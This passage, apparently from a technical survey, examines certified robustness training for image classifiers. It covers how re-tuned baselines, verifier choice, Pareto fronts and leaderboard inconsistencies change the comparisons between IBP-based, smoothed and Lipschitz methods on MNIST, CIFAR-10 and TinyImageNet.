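| Dataset and radius | IBP, quoted | MTL-IBP, quoted | Lead, quoted | IBP, re-run | MTL-IBP, re-run | Lead, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.38% | 0.43 | 98.26% | 98.37% | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.62% | 0.52 | 93.80% | 93.90% | 0.10 |
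| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 63.24% | 10.39 | 55.99% | 64.41% | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.44% | 0.47 | 35.28% | 35.41% | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 26.09% | 8.22 | 19.82% | 27.73% | 7.91 |

On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead shrank by roughly three quarters, to between 10 and 13 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, it kept most of its lead. MTL-IBP is therefore much better than IBP at small radii on colour images, but its advantage elsewhere came mainly from weak baselines.

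IBP gained 3.14 points at 2/255, partly because of the verifier. A comparison by Kaulen and colleagues indicates that the quoted IBP figure relied on incomplete verification. The quoted MTL-IBP figure relied on a complete verifier. Replacing interval bounds with a complete verifier raises the certified accuracy of the IBP network in CTBench by 1.77 points. If the older network would have gained about as much, the remaining 1.4 points came from better settings and code.

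On MNIST at 0.3, tuning raised IBP's certified accuracy more than the corrected code did. With the published settings, the CTBench code gave 93.18%, almost the same as the quoted 93.10%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues warn that this breakdown is not exact, because the corrected code permits settings that the old code did not, and the quoted figure was the best of three runs.

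Higher certified accuracy often came with lower clean accuracy. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 53.97% to 57.11%, but clean accuracy fell from 71.52% to 67.60%. Five of the six methods lost clean accuracy at this radius. Mao and colleagues say they aimed for certified accuracy and regarded gains in clean accuracy as a bonus. The CROWN-IBP results alone don't show whether the method has to lose clean accuracy or whether better settings would avoid the loss.

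### Comparing fronts instead of points

One way to compare training methods at a single radius is to train many networks with each method, discard those that another network dominates in clean and certified accuracy, and compare the remaining Pareto fronts.

*Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) had already compared methods by curves, with average certified radius as the measure of robustness. It varied κ for IBP and for the paper's method, which sets a separate radius for each training image. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 18% of the permitted maximum for the paper's method and 9% for IBP.

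Nurlanov and colleagues also found that IBP with a tuned κ matched SABR under the same verifier. However, that verifier used only interval bounds, which are too weak for SABR networks. In CTBench at 2/255, interval bounds certify only 12.12% of test images for the SABR network, while a complete verifier certifies 63.61%. Comparing methods under one verifier is fair only if the verifier is strong enough for each of them.

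Kaulen and colleagues compared fronts at a fixed radius with a complete verifier. For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 trials, training one network per trial. The searches used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the settings predicted to extend the front the most. They varied κ, β, τ and α along with the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the strength of the attack and the training radius. Complete verification of all 300 networks would have taken too long, so the searches used faster incomplete methods, and the complete verifier ran only on networks from the resulting fronts.

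The next table gives the clean accuracy, then the certified accuracy, of the network that Kaulen and colleagues chose from each front for comparison with CTBench.

| Benchmark | Method | Quoted | CTBench | From the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
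| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
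| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP have points on the combined front of all four methods. SABR is ahead at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy, though the difference is slight on CIFAR-10.

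At 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP are competitive where clean accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP are competitive where certified accuracy is high, but the differences are modest throughout. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are nearly equal. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled since the first IBP methods.

### What the fronts change about CTBench

On the fronts at 2/255, the re-tuned CROWN-IBP network has 8.73 points more clean accuracy and 3.83 points more certified accuracy than the CTBench one. It also dominates the originally published result, so the loss of clean accuracy in CTBench was avoidable. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the method, because Kaulen and colleagues left out a shortcut that CTBench uses to bound the loss with less computation.

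SABR's position on TinyImageNet changes even more. In CTBench, it trails MTL-IBP by 5.39 points in clean accuracy and 6.77 in certified accuracy. After re-tuning, neither method is better on both measures. A likely reason is the box size, which τ sets. Mao and colleagues mostly kept the values from earlier papers and used τ = 0.4 here, while Kaulen and colleagues searched from 0.001 to 0.5 and found τ to be one of the most influential settings.

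At 8/255, the new results support CTBench's finding that the methods reach almost the same certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in clean accuracy is smaller, at 3.20 points for the two re-tuned networks in the table, compared with 5.77 points in CTBench.

Differences in code probably don't explain these revisions. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published CIFAR-10 configurations with their own library and obtained similar accuracies under incomplete verification. But code can matter in other cases. When Mao and colleagues trained a smaller network on MNIST with IBP, certified accuracy was 92.88% with the CTBench code and 81.81% with an earlier code base.

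The search ranks networks by incomplete verification, so it can miss a network that only a complete verifier can certify well. This affects MTL-IBP in particular. Among the MTL-IBP networks on the front for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the rank correlation between certified accuracy under incomplete and complete verification was only 0.33, compared with 0.98 at 8/255. The true front at 2/255 may therefore be better than the one the search found. However, tuning on the test set and training each configuration only once make the fronts look somewhat better than they are.

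The comparison covers only IBP-based methods and the ℓ∞ norm, and its main results come from one seven-layer network on images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet, a network with a special Lipschitz architecture, has a clean accuracy of 54.84% and a certified accuracy of 40.39%, about five points more than any IBP-based result in the table.

Computing time is another obstacle. For the four methods at 2/255, the searches and complete verification took about 4,760 hours, or 198 days, on a single H100 GPU. Kaulen and colleagues found that 50 trials per search were usually enough for a good approximation, although some improvements appeared only after 75. They advise groups with less computing power to shorten the verifier's time limit before reducing the number of trials.

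### When the required clean accuracy reverses the order

Suppose a developer has to choose between two of the re-tuned TinyImageNet networks. The SABR network has a clean accuracy of 40.61% and a certified accuracy of 28.86%. The MTL-IBP network has 39.75% and 30.67%.

If the application needs at least 39% clean accuracy, both networks qualify and the developer should take MTL-IBP, which has 1.81 points more certified accuracy. If it needs 40%, only SABR qualifies. A ranking by certified accuracy puts MTL-IBP first in both cases. The MTL-IBP front contains only two networks, and neither exceeds 39.80% clean accuracy, although a longer search might find one that does.

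Many applications have no fixed minimum for clean accuracy, but the developer may have an estimate of how often attacks occur. If an attacker perturbs a random share q of the inputs by up to ε, the expected accuracy is at least

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{certified accuracy}$$

The SABR network, with 42.10% clean and 27.42% certified accuracy, has a better guarantee than the MTL-IBP network, with 39.75% and 30.67%, if q is below 42%. Above 42%, MTL-IBP is better. If q is below about 18%, an ordinarily trained network has the best guarantee of the three even if no input is certifiable, because its clean accuracy is higher, at 47.96% as measured by Mao and colleagues. The formula does not hold if the attacker can choose which inputs to perturb.

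### How large the distortions are

The evidence allows a rough ordering of the distortions. The sizes below come from different networks, and the effects overlap.

| Distortion | Case | Effect on certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tuned baseline | SABR on TinyImageNet | 7.9 points |
| Quoted figure from a weaker verifier | IBP and CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 1.4 to 2.3 points |
| Choice of trade-off point | Pairs of networks trained by the same method | 0.2 to 1.5 points |
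| Training radius | No separate measurement | Unknown |

The figure for under-tuning comes from comparing the SABR network in CTBench with the re-tuned one, which has 40.61% clean accuracy and 28.86% certified accuracy. The re-tuned network's clean accuracy is also 10 points higher. CTBench was itself an attempt to tune every method fairly, so a baseline can remain under-tuned even after a careful search. The effect is smaller at large radii. At 8/255, the largest gain in certified accuracy over CTBench in the table of fronts is 1.8 points, for CROWN-IBP.

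The verifier's effect is the increase in certified accuracy that Mao and colleagues found when they replaced CROWN-IBP bounds with a complete verifier on the same network. The increase is much larger for newer methods (18.8 points for SABR), but papers on those methods already use complete verifiers. Copying published figures therefore mainly makes older baselines look weaker than they are.

The range for the trade-off point comes from the two networks per method that Kaulen and colleagues list for each CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet benchmark. Clean accuracy differs by up to 2.6 points within a pair. Full fronts extend further, so the effect can be larger. Half a point is enough to change the order of the leading methods at 8/255.

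The training radius is also a setting, and it can differ from the certification radius. Training at a larger radius can leave a margin that makes verification easier. In CTBench, every method trains at 0.2 for certification at 0.1 on MNIST. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR trains at 3/255, but IBP and MTL-IBP train at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues let every method train at up to twice the certification radius and found that the ratio of the two radii strongly influenced SABR on all their main benchmarks. For IBP, larger ratios gave higher certified accuracy at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet. Tuning this ratio only for a new method gives that method an unfair advantage.

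A large mismatch between the two radii would matter more than any difference in the table. The MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues tuned for 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 54.28%, so its certified accuracy at 2/255 can't exceed that. The network tuned for 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 64.41% at that radius, at least 10 points higher, although both networks were trained by the same method.

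### How a 2026 method reports its gains

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, resembles MTL-IBP but replaces the loss under attack with one that uses a second network trained to resist attacks. This loss trains the first network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the second gives the clean images. As in MTL-IBP, a weight α controls the share of the interval loss.

The main AD-CERT comparison reports one network per method and ranks methods by certified accuracy. It takes most of the baseline results from CTBench, which used the verifier MN-BaB, but uses α,β-CROWN for AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, AD-CERT's certified accuracy exceeds the best earlier result for a ReLU network by 0.37 points on average. This is less than the 0.5 points that Kaulen and colleagues attribute to random variation between runs.

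CC-DIST comes closest to AD-CERT in all three cases. It also learns from a second network, but it matches that network's internal features. Its certified accuracy is 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than AD-CERT's, but its clean accuracy is 1.44 to 3.72 points higher, so a user who needs high clean accuracy might choose CC-DIST.

Melis and colleagues then compared the two methods with the same code, second network and verifier, using AD-CERT's settings for both. AD-CERT's lead at 2/255 grew from 0.48 to 5.40 points, mostly because CC-DIST scored 59.80% instead of its published 64.60%. They acknowledge that further tuning of CC-DIST might reduce the gap, but note that the most important shared settings match those in the original CC-DIST paper. The published result shows that CC-DIST can do much better than it did here, so 0.48 points is the safer estimate of AD-CERT's lead.

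The re-tuned older methods are also stronger baselines for AD-CERT than the CTBench figures. On TinyImageNet, a re-tuned SABR network has 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy, both higher than AD-CERT's 40.06% and 28.19%. On MNIST at 0.3, one of the re-tuned IBP networks has a certified accuracy of 94.00%, compared with 93.98% for AD-CERT. AD-CERT still has higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 65.08% compared with 64.54% for the re-tuned MTL-IBP network in the table of fronts, but its clean accuracy is 0.66 points lower. These comparisons use only a few AD-CERT networks but the best of 300 trials for each older method, so AD-CERT might improve with a similar search.

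Melis and colleagues show how AD-CERT's accuracies change over eight values of α on TinyImageNet. A corresponding curve for each main rival would let readers compare the methods at any required clean accuracy. Producing these curves need not require a full search. Kaulen and colleagues tested 20 values of α for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, with all other settings fixed at published values, and compared the resulting fronts with those from their full search under incomplete verification. The fronts were similar at 8/255, but at 2/255 the full search found some better networks. This shortcut requires good published settings, which a new method doesn't yet have.

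## Comparing kinds of certificate and reading leaderboards

Leaderboards compare methods from different families, which rarely share a network, a verifier or even a kind of certificate. Li and colleagues keep the main leaderboard for certified accuracy, which has a separate table for each dataset, norm and radius. Each table ranks papers by the highest certified accuracy they report.

The survey by Li and colleagues also contains a benchmark, which is easy to confuse with the leaderboard. They ran the methods with their own toolbox for the benchmark but collected the leaderboard's figures from papers. Mao and colleagues call the benchmark outdated because its best certified accuracies are 89% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The survey's leaderboard already listed 93.20% and 60.5% for deterministic methods.

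The printed leaderboard covers peer-reviewed papers up to August 2022. The online version has grown since then and includes preprints. It accepts probabilistic certificates only at 99.9% confidence or higher. Each row gives the paper, its certified accuracy, the type of certificate (deterministic or probabilistic), the venue and sometimes a comment. No column gives the clean accuracy, network, verifier, training data or number of test images, so readers often have to look these up in the paper.

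### Checking entries against their papers

These five entries show what can lie behind a figure.

| Setting | Entry | Listed | Behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1.0 | Cohen and colleagues | 39% | Read from a plot; the paper's own table has 37% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | SmoothMix | 70.7% | Certified at a radius of 1.75 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 1/255 | Cohen and colleagues | 28.6% | Converted from an ℓ2 certificate |
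| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Network with curvature bounds | 69.79% | Certified against one rival class only |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | Lipschitz network | 70.1% | Trained with generated images; 66.9% without them |

The first error, 39% instead of 37%, amounts to only about ten images, because Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images. Their CIFAR-10 entry at a radius of 0.25 was also read from a plot and is one point too low, at 60% on the leaderboard and 61% in the paper. Two more entries from the same plots, 22% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 and 19% on ImageNet at 2.0, match the paper. An error of one or two points can still change the ranking. The entry just below the 39% is also 39%, so the corrected figure would drop a place.

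SmoothMix, a training method for smoothed classifiers, has a certified accuracy of 70.7% at radius 1.75. The ball of radius 1.75 contains the ball of radius 1.58, so 70.7% is a valid lower bound at 1.58, but the actual figure may be higher. The leader in that table has 73.0%, and the result at 1.75 doesn't show whether SmoothMix would beat it at 1.58.

The same reasoning changes the leader for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The highest entry in the table for that radius is a Lipschitz network with 78.1%, but according to a note below the table, it omits stronger results implied by certificates at 0.25. The table for 0.25 lists smoothed classifiers with 81% and 79.3%, and both must do at least as well at the smaller radius. The record at 36/255 is therefore at least 81%.

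A simple check supports the converted entry. An ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 on ImageNet requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52, and the table in Cohen and colleagues' paper lists 29% at 1.5. A comment on the leaderboard identifies this conversion. The top two CIFAR-10 entries at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, smoothed classifiers with 68.2% and 63.8%, have no such comment but are almost certainly conversions too. The paper behind the 68.2% also has entries of 81% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 40% at 1.0, so 68.2% is plausible at the required radius of 0.435.

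The network with curvature bounds has a more serious problem. Its method limits how quickly the network's gradient can change, and the 69.79% counts an input as certified if the class with the second-highest score cannot overtake the correct one. If the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, proving that the second class stays behind does not rule out the third winning somewhere in the ball. The leaderboard lists this as a loose certification, but a loose certificate normally understates robustness, and this figure may overstate it. The figure is an upper bound on what the method would certify against all rival classes, so it does not belong in the same ranking.

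Extra training images raise certified accuracy without making the training method better. In the last row of the table, generated images add 3.2 points. Two other pairs of entries suggest gains of a similar size, but the higher figure in each pair comes from a later paper, so other changes may have contributed. LOT, a Lipschitz network, rises from 64.49% to 69.05% at 36/255 with images from a diffusion model, and SortNet rises from 40.39% to 41.78% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Several of the highest smoothed entries for CIFAR-10, including the 81% and the 68.2%, used additional unlabelled images.

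The number of test images also limits what a ranking can show. Seven smoothed classifiers on ImageNet have listed certified accuracies between 42.2% and 45% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. If the papers reporting them used the usual 500 images, this 2.8-point range is smaller than the sampling margin of any one entry.

Even copying a radius from a paper can make a comparison invalid. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues compare their classifier with an earlier method on CIFAR-10, using that method's preprocessing. They warn that these radii are not comparable with the CIFAR-10 radii elsewhere in their paper.

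### Deterministic and smoothed entries in one column

Li and colleagues evaluated deterministic and probabilistic verification separately in their benchmark, because the two certificates mean different things and apply to different kinds of model. The leaderboard ranks them together and distinguishes them only by a label. In its ImageNet results at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, the two kinds contrast sharply.

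| Entry | Type | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DensePure, smoothing with a diffusion model | Probabilistic | 67.0% |
| Second-best entry, also with a diffusion model | Probabilistic | 54.3% |
| Best entry without a diffusion model | Probabilistic | 45% |
| Cohen and colleagues, corrected | Probabilistic | 37% |
| Lipschitz network | Deterministic | 14.20% |

The difference between a proof and a confidence statement accounts for very little of the gap between 67.0% and 14.20%. If DensePure's 67.0% came from 500 images, each with a 0.1% chance of error, correcting for false certificates would lower it to about 66.0%.

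Results for the ℓ1 norm support this. Some smoothed classifiers there have deterministic certificates, so "deterministic" does not always mean an unsmoothed network. Li and colleagues describe smoothing with a special discrete noise distribution that needs no estimate from random samples. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0, it has a certified accuracy of 63.07%, compared with 63% for the best probabilistic entry. On ImageNet at the same radius, it has 49%, compared with 55%. Exact certificates therefore need not lower certified accuracy by tens of points.

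The choice of network probably matters much more. Smoothing works with any base classifier, whereas Lipschitz certificates restrict the architecture. The usual Lipschitz bounds are loose for ordinary residual networks, whose layers add their input to their output, so designers have had to change the layers.

Cohen and colleagues partly separated the effect of the method from that of the network. They took a small residual network trained and certified by a later version of Wong and Kolter's method, then used the same architecture as the base classifier for smoothing. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. With a 110-layer base classifier, it was ahead at every radius, so its lead at the smallest radii came from the larger network. Cohen and colleagues attribute smoothing's advantage with the small network to the older training method, which constrained the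 network so strongly that many of its weights became zero.

The effect of pre-training is harder to judge. The two highest ImageNet entries remove noise with large diffusion models, and DensePure is 22 points ahead of the best entry without one. Such a defense also draws on the images used to train its diffusion model. The leaderboard has no column for those images or for any used to pre-train the classifier, so a reader cannot tell how much of the lead depends on them.

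The entries also differ in how much computation they need. A Lipschitz network certifies an image in one pass, whereas the usual smoothing procedure needs about 100,000. Smoothing takes far less computation when it only predicts, and Cohen and colleagues needed only 0.15 seconds for a prediction with 100 noisy copies. DensePure must also remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Cullen and colleagues point out that the copies can be processed in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

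The leaderboard's order is useful to a developer who needs high certified accuracy on ImageNet and has enough compute for the sampling. A developer who needs a certificate with every answer, within milliseconds, cannot use the 67.0% classifier. A researcher cannot tell from the two figures which certification method is better, because the network, the data and the computing budget differ as well as the method.

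### How the record depends on the family

"State of the art" often means the best result within one family of methods. Mao and colleagues say that their re-tuned networks set new records everywhere except on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, where they fell 0.03 points short of the earlier MTL-IBP result of 35.44%. SortNet had already reached 40.39% in 2022, so the claim is accurate only for methods based on interval bounds.

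SortNet grew out of networks designed for the ℓ∞ norm. Li and colleagues describe the basic unit of those networks, which measures the largest difference between its input x and a stored vector w:

$$u(x)=\|x-w\|_\infty+b$$

If no input value changes by more than ε, the unit's output changes by at most ε, and so does each output of a network built from such units. The predicted label is therefore certified if its output exceeds every other class's by more than 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the correct class must lead by more than 16/255, or about 0.063, and checking this takes one pass through the network.

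The ranking of the two families changes with the setting.

| Setting, ℓ∞ norm | Best interval-based entry | SortNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63.78% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.44% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.39% | 18.18% |

SortNet leads by about five points at the largest radius and trails by seven or eight at the two smaller ones. A paper that evaluated only one of these settings could make either family look clearly better, depending on which it chose. Neither column includes networks trained on generated images; training on them would raise SortNet to 41.78% at 8/255.

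Smoothing's ranking depends just as much on which smoothed classifier is used as the baseline. Mao and colleagues compared their networks with adaptive randomized smoothing, a recent method. At the best noise level for each radius, it certified 51.98% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255. They conclude, in line with earlier work, that deterministic methods dominate under the ℓ∞ norm. Yet the top leaderboard entry at 2/255 is the 2019 smoothed classifier, with 68.2%.

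The extra unlabelled images used to train that entry's classifier probably explain part of the difference. At 8/255, where a converted certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, the conclusion of Mao and colleagues seems to hold. At 2/255, it holds only if the comparison excludes classifiers trained with additional data.

Researchers can also overlook a whole family of methods. Mao and colleagues limit CTBench to the ℓ∞ norm because, they say, no scalable deterministic training method exists for other norms. This is a fair description of training with interval bounds, but Lipschitz networks already had deterministic ℓ2 certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

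### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most recent published papers on the online leaderboard are from a 2024 conference, so it lacks later results. The table compares the leaderboard's highest deterministic ℓ∞ entries with the best figures from three later papers: the benchmark of Mao and colleagues (2025), the re-tuned networks of Kaulen and colleagues (2026) and the AD-CERT networks of Melis and colleagues (2026). All the later figures come from interval-based methods.

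| Setting, ℓ∞ norm | Highest on the leaderboard | Later result | Source of the later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.43% | 98.52% | Mao and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.02% | 94.00% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63.78% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.78% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.39% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues |

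The later work improves on earlier results by more than two points only on TinyImageNet. On MNIST at 0.3, a result from 2021 is still narrowly ahead. SortNet with generated images has the highest result on CIFAR-10, 41.78%. Even without those images, SortNet is more than four points ahead of the later interval-based result.

For ℓ2 Lipschitz networks, the leaderboard's highest CIFAR-10 entries are 78.1% at a radius of 36/255, 69.5% at 0.25 and 35.1% at 1.0. All three come from one paper, which the leaderboard still lists as a preprint. A new Lipschitz network should at least be compared with these results, and anyone claiming a record in 2026 also needs to search newer papers.

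### What VNN-COMP and RobustBench rank

Two other rankings are often mentioned alongside certified accuracy, but they measure different things.

| Ranking | Held fixed | Free to vary | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy leaderboard | Dataset, norm, radius | Network, training, data, verifier | Share of test inputs classified correctly and certified |
| VNN-COMP | Networks, properties, time limits, price of the machine | Verifier | Points for problems solved |
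| RobustBench | Dataset, norm, radius, attack | Network, training, data | Share of test inputs still correct under attack |

In VNN-COMP, every verifier works on the same networks, so a better score reflects a better verifier. The score does not measure how robust those networks are, because a verifier earns full points on a problem whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample, and the problems need not be a representative sample of a test set. The ranking therefore helps an author choose a verifier, but not a classifier.

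RobustBench ranks classifiers, but by adversarial accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined all 186 of its adversarially trained models, which fall into four groups.

| Dataset and norm | Radius | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
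| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

Only the first setting also has a table on the certified leaderboard. An ImageNet radius of 4/255 is well beyond what smoothing can certify by conversion, since it would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, twice the largest radius customarily used.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most robust model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an adversarial accuracy of 75.28%, while the highest certified accuracy is 41.78%. Most of this 33.5-point gap seems to have causes other than the need for a proof. Mao and colleagues trained their seven-layer network with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training, and it reached an adversarial accuracy of only 42.48%. The same architecture reached a certified accuracy of 35.41% with MTL-IBP, so the gap between networks of the same architecture is about seven points. The RobustBench leader has 94 layers and may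 also have been trained on more data.

A new attack could still lower the 75.28%. RobustBench reduces this risk by excluding some classifiers that standard attacks cannot test properly, such as those whose gradients are zero.

Li and colleagues found that certified robustness and strong attacks such as PGD rank empirical defences consistently on small and medium-sized networks. This does not extend to large networks. At 8/255, Mao and colleagues' seven-layer PGD-trained network had slightly higher adversarial accuracy than their IBP network (35.93% against 35.48%), but the verifier certified the PGD-trained network on none of the ten images tested.

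### The clean accuracy a defence gives up

Bunzel argues that robustness papers hide how much accuracy a defense loses by reporting the defended model's clean accuracy without that of an undefended model. A clean accuracy of 84% means little to a developer who does not know whether an undefended model would have reached 86% or 94%.

The CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at 8/255 have an average clean accuracy 12.01 points below that of the best ordinary model. Part of this gap comes from the ordinary model's better architecture. When Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap fell to 7.59 points. For the 41 models with an exact match, it was 7.92 points.

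The same comparison for certified training shows a much larger drop in clean accuracy at this radius. The seven-layer network in CTBench has a clean accuracy of 91.27% after ordinary training. Training with MTL-IBP lowers it by 12.45 points for a radius of 2/255 and by 36.99 points for 8/255. This drop is not visible on a leaderboard that lists only certified accuracy. Bunzel proposes including a reference figure from an ordinary model, which would take one extra column.

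### What a comparable entry should include

The table shows the fields that would make an entry comparable, filled in for the MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Dataset and test inputs | CIFAR-10, all 10,000 test images |
| Norm and radius | ℓ∞, 2/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Certified accuracy | 64.41% |
| Clean accuracy | 78.82% |
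| Adversarial accuracy and attack | 67.69%, under PGD and the verifier's own branch-and-bound attack |
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 91.27%, same architecture |
| Type of certificate | Deterministic, against all rival classes in the stated norm |
| Verifier | Interval bounds, then CROWN-IBP, then MN-BaB |
| Time limit and hardware | 1,000 seconds per image on an Nvidia L4 |
| Undecided inputs | 328 |
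| Network | Seven layers, more than ten million parameters |
| Training data | CIFAR-10 training set, with random flips and crops |
| Training radius | 2/255 for the interval bounds, 4/255 for the attack |
| Main training settings | Weight of 0.01 on the interval loss, 160 passes over the data |
| Choice of settings | By results on the test set, according to Kaulen and colleagues |
| Repeated training | Three runs, mean 64.00%, standard deviation 0.37 points |
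| Computing time | About 10 hours to train and 75 hours to certify |
| Cost of one prediction | One pass through the network |
| Code and trained network | Both public |

For a smoothed classifier, the entry should list the noise level σ, the number of noisy copies and the permitted chance of error instead of the verifier and time limit. The compute needed for one prediction depends on how many copies the deployed classifier uses. For a Lipschitz network, the entry should give the Lipschitz bound and the method used to compute it. If the certificate was converted from another norm, the entry should also give the original norm and radius. It should name any pre-trained model the classifier used and that model's training data.

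Mao and colleagues published most of the information in this table, but readers have to gather it from the main text and several appendices. An entry could also link to the outcomes for individual test images, which paired comparisons require.
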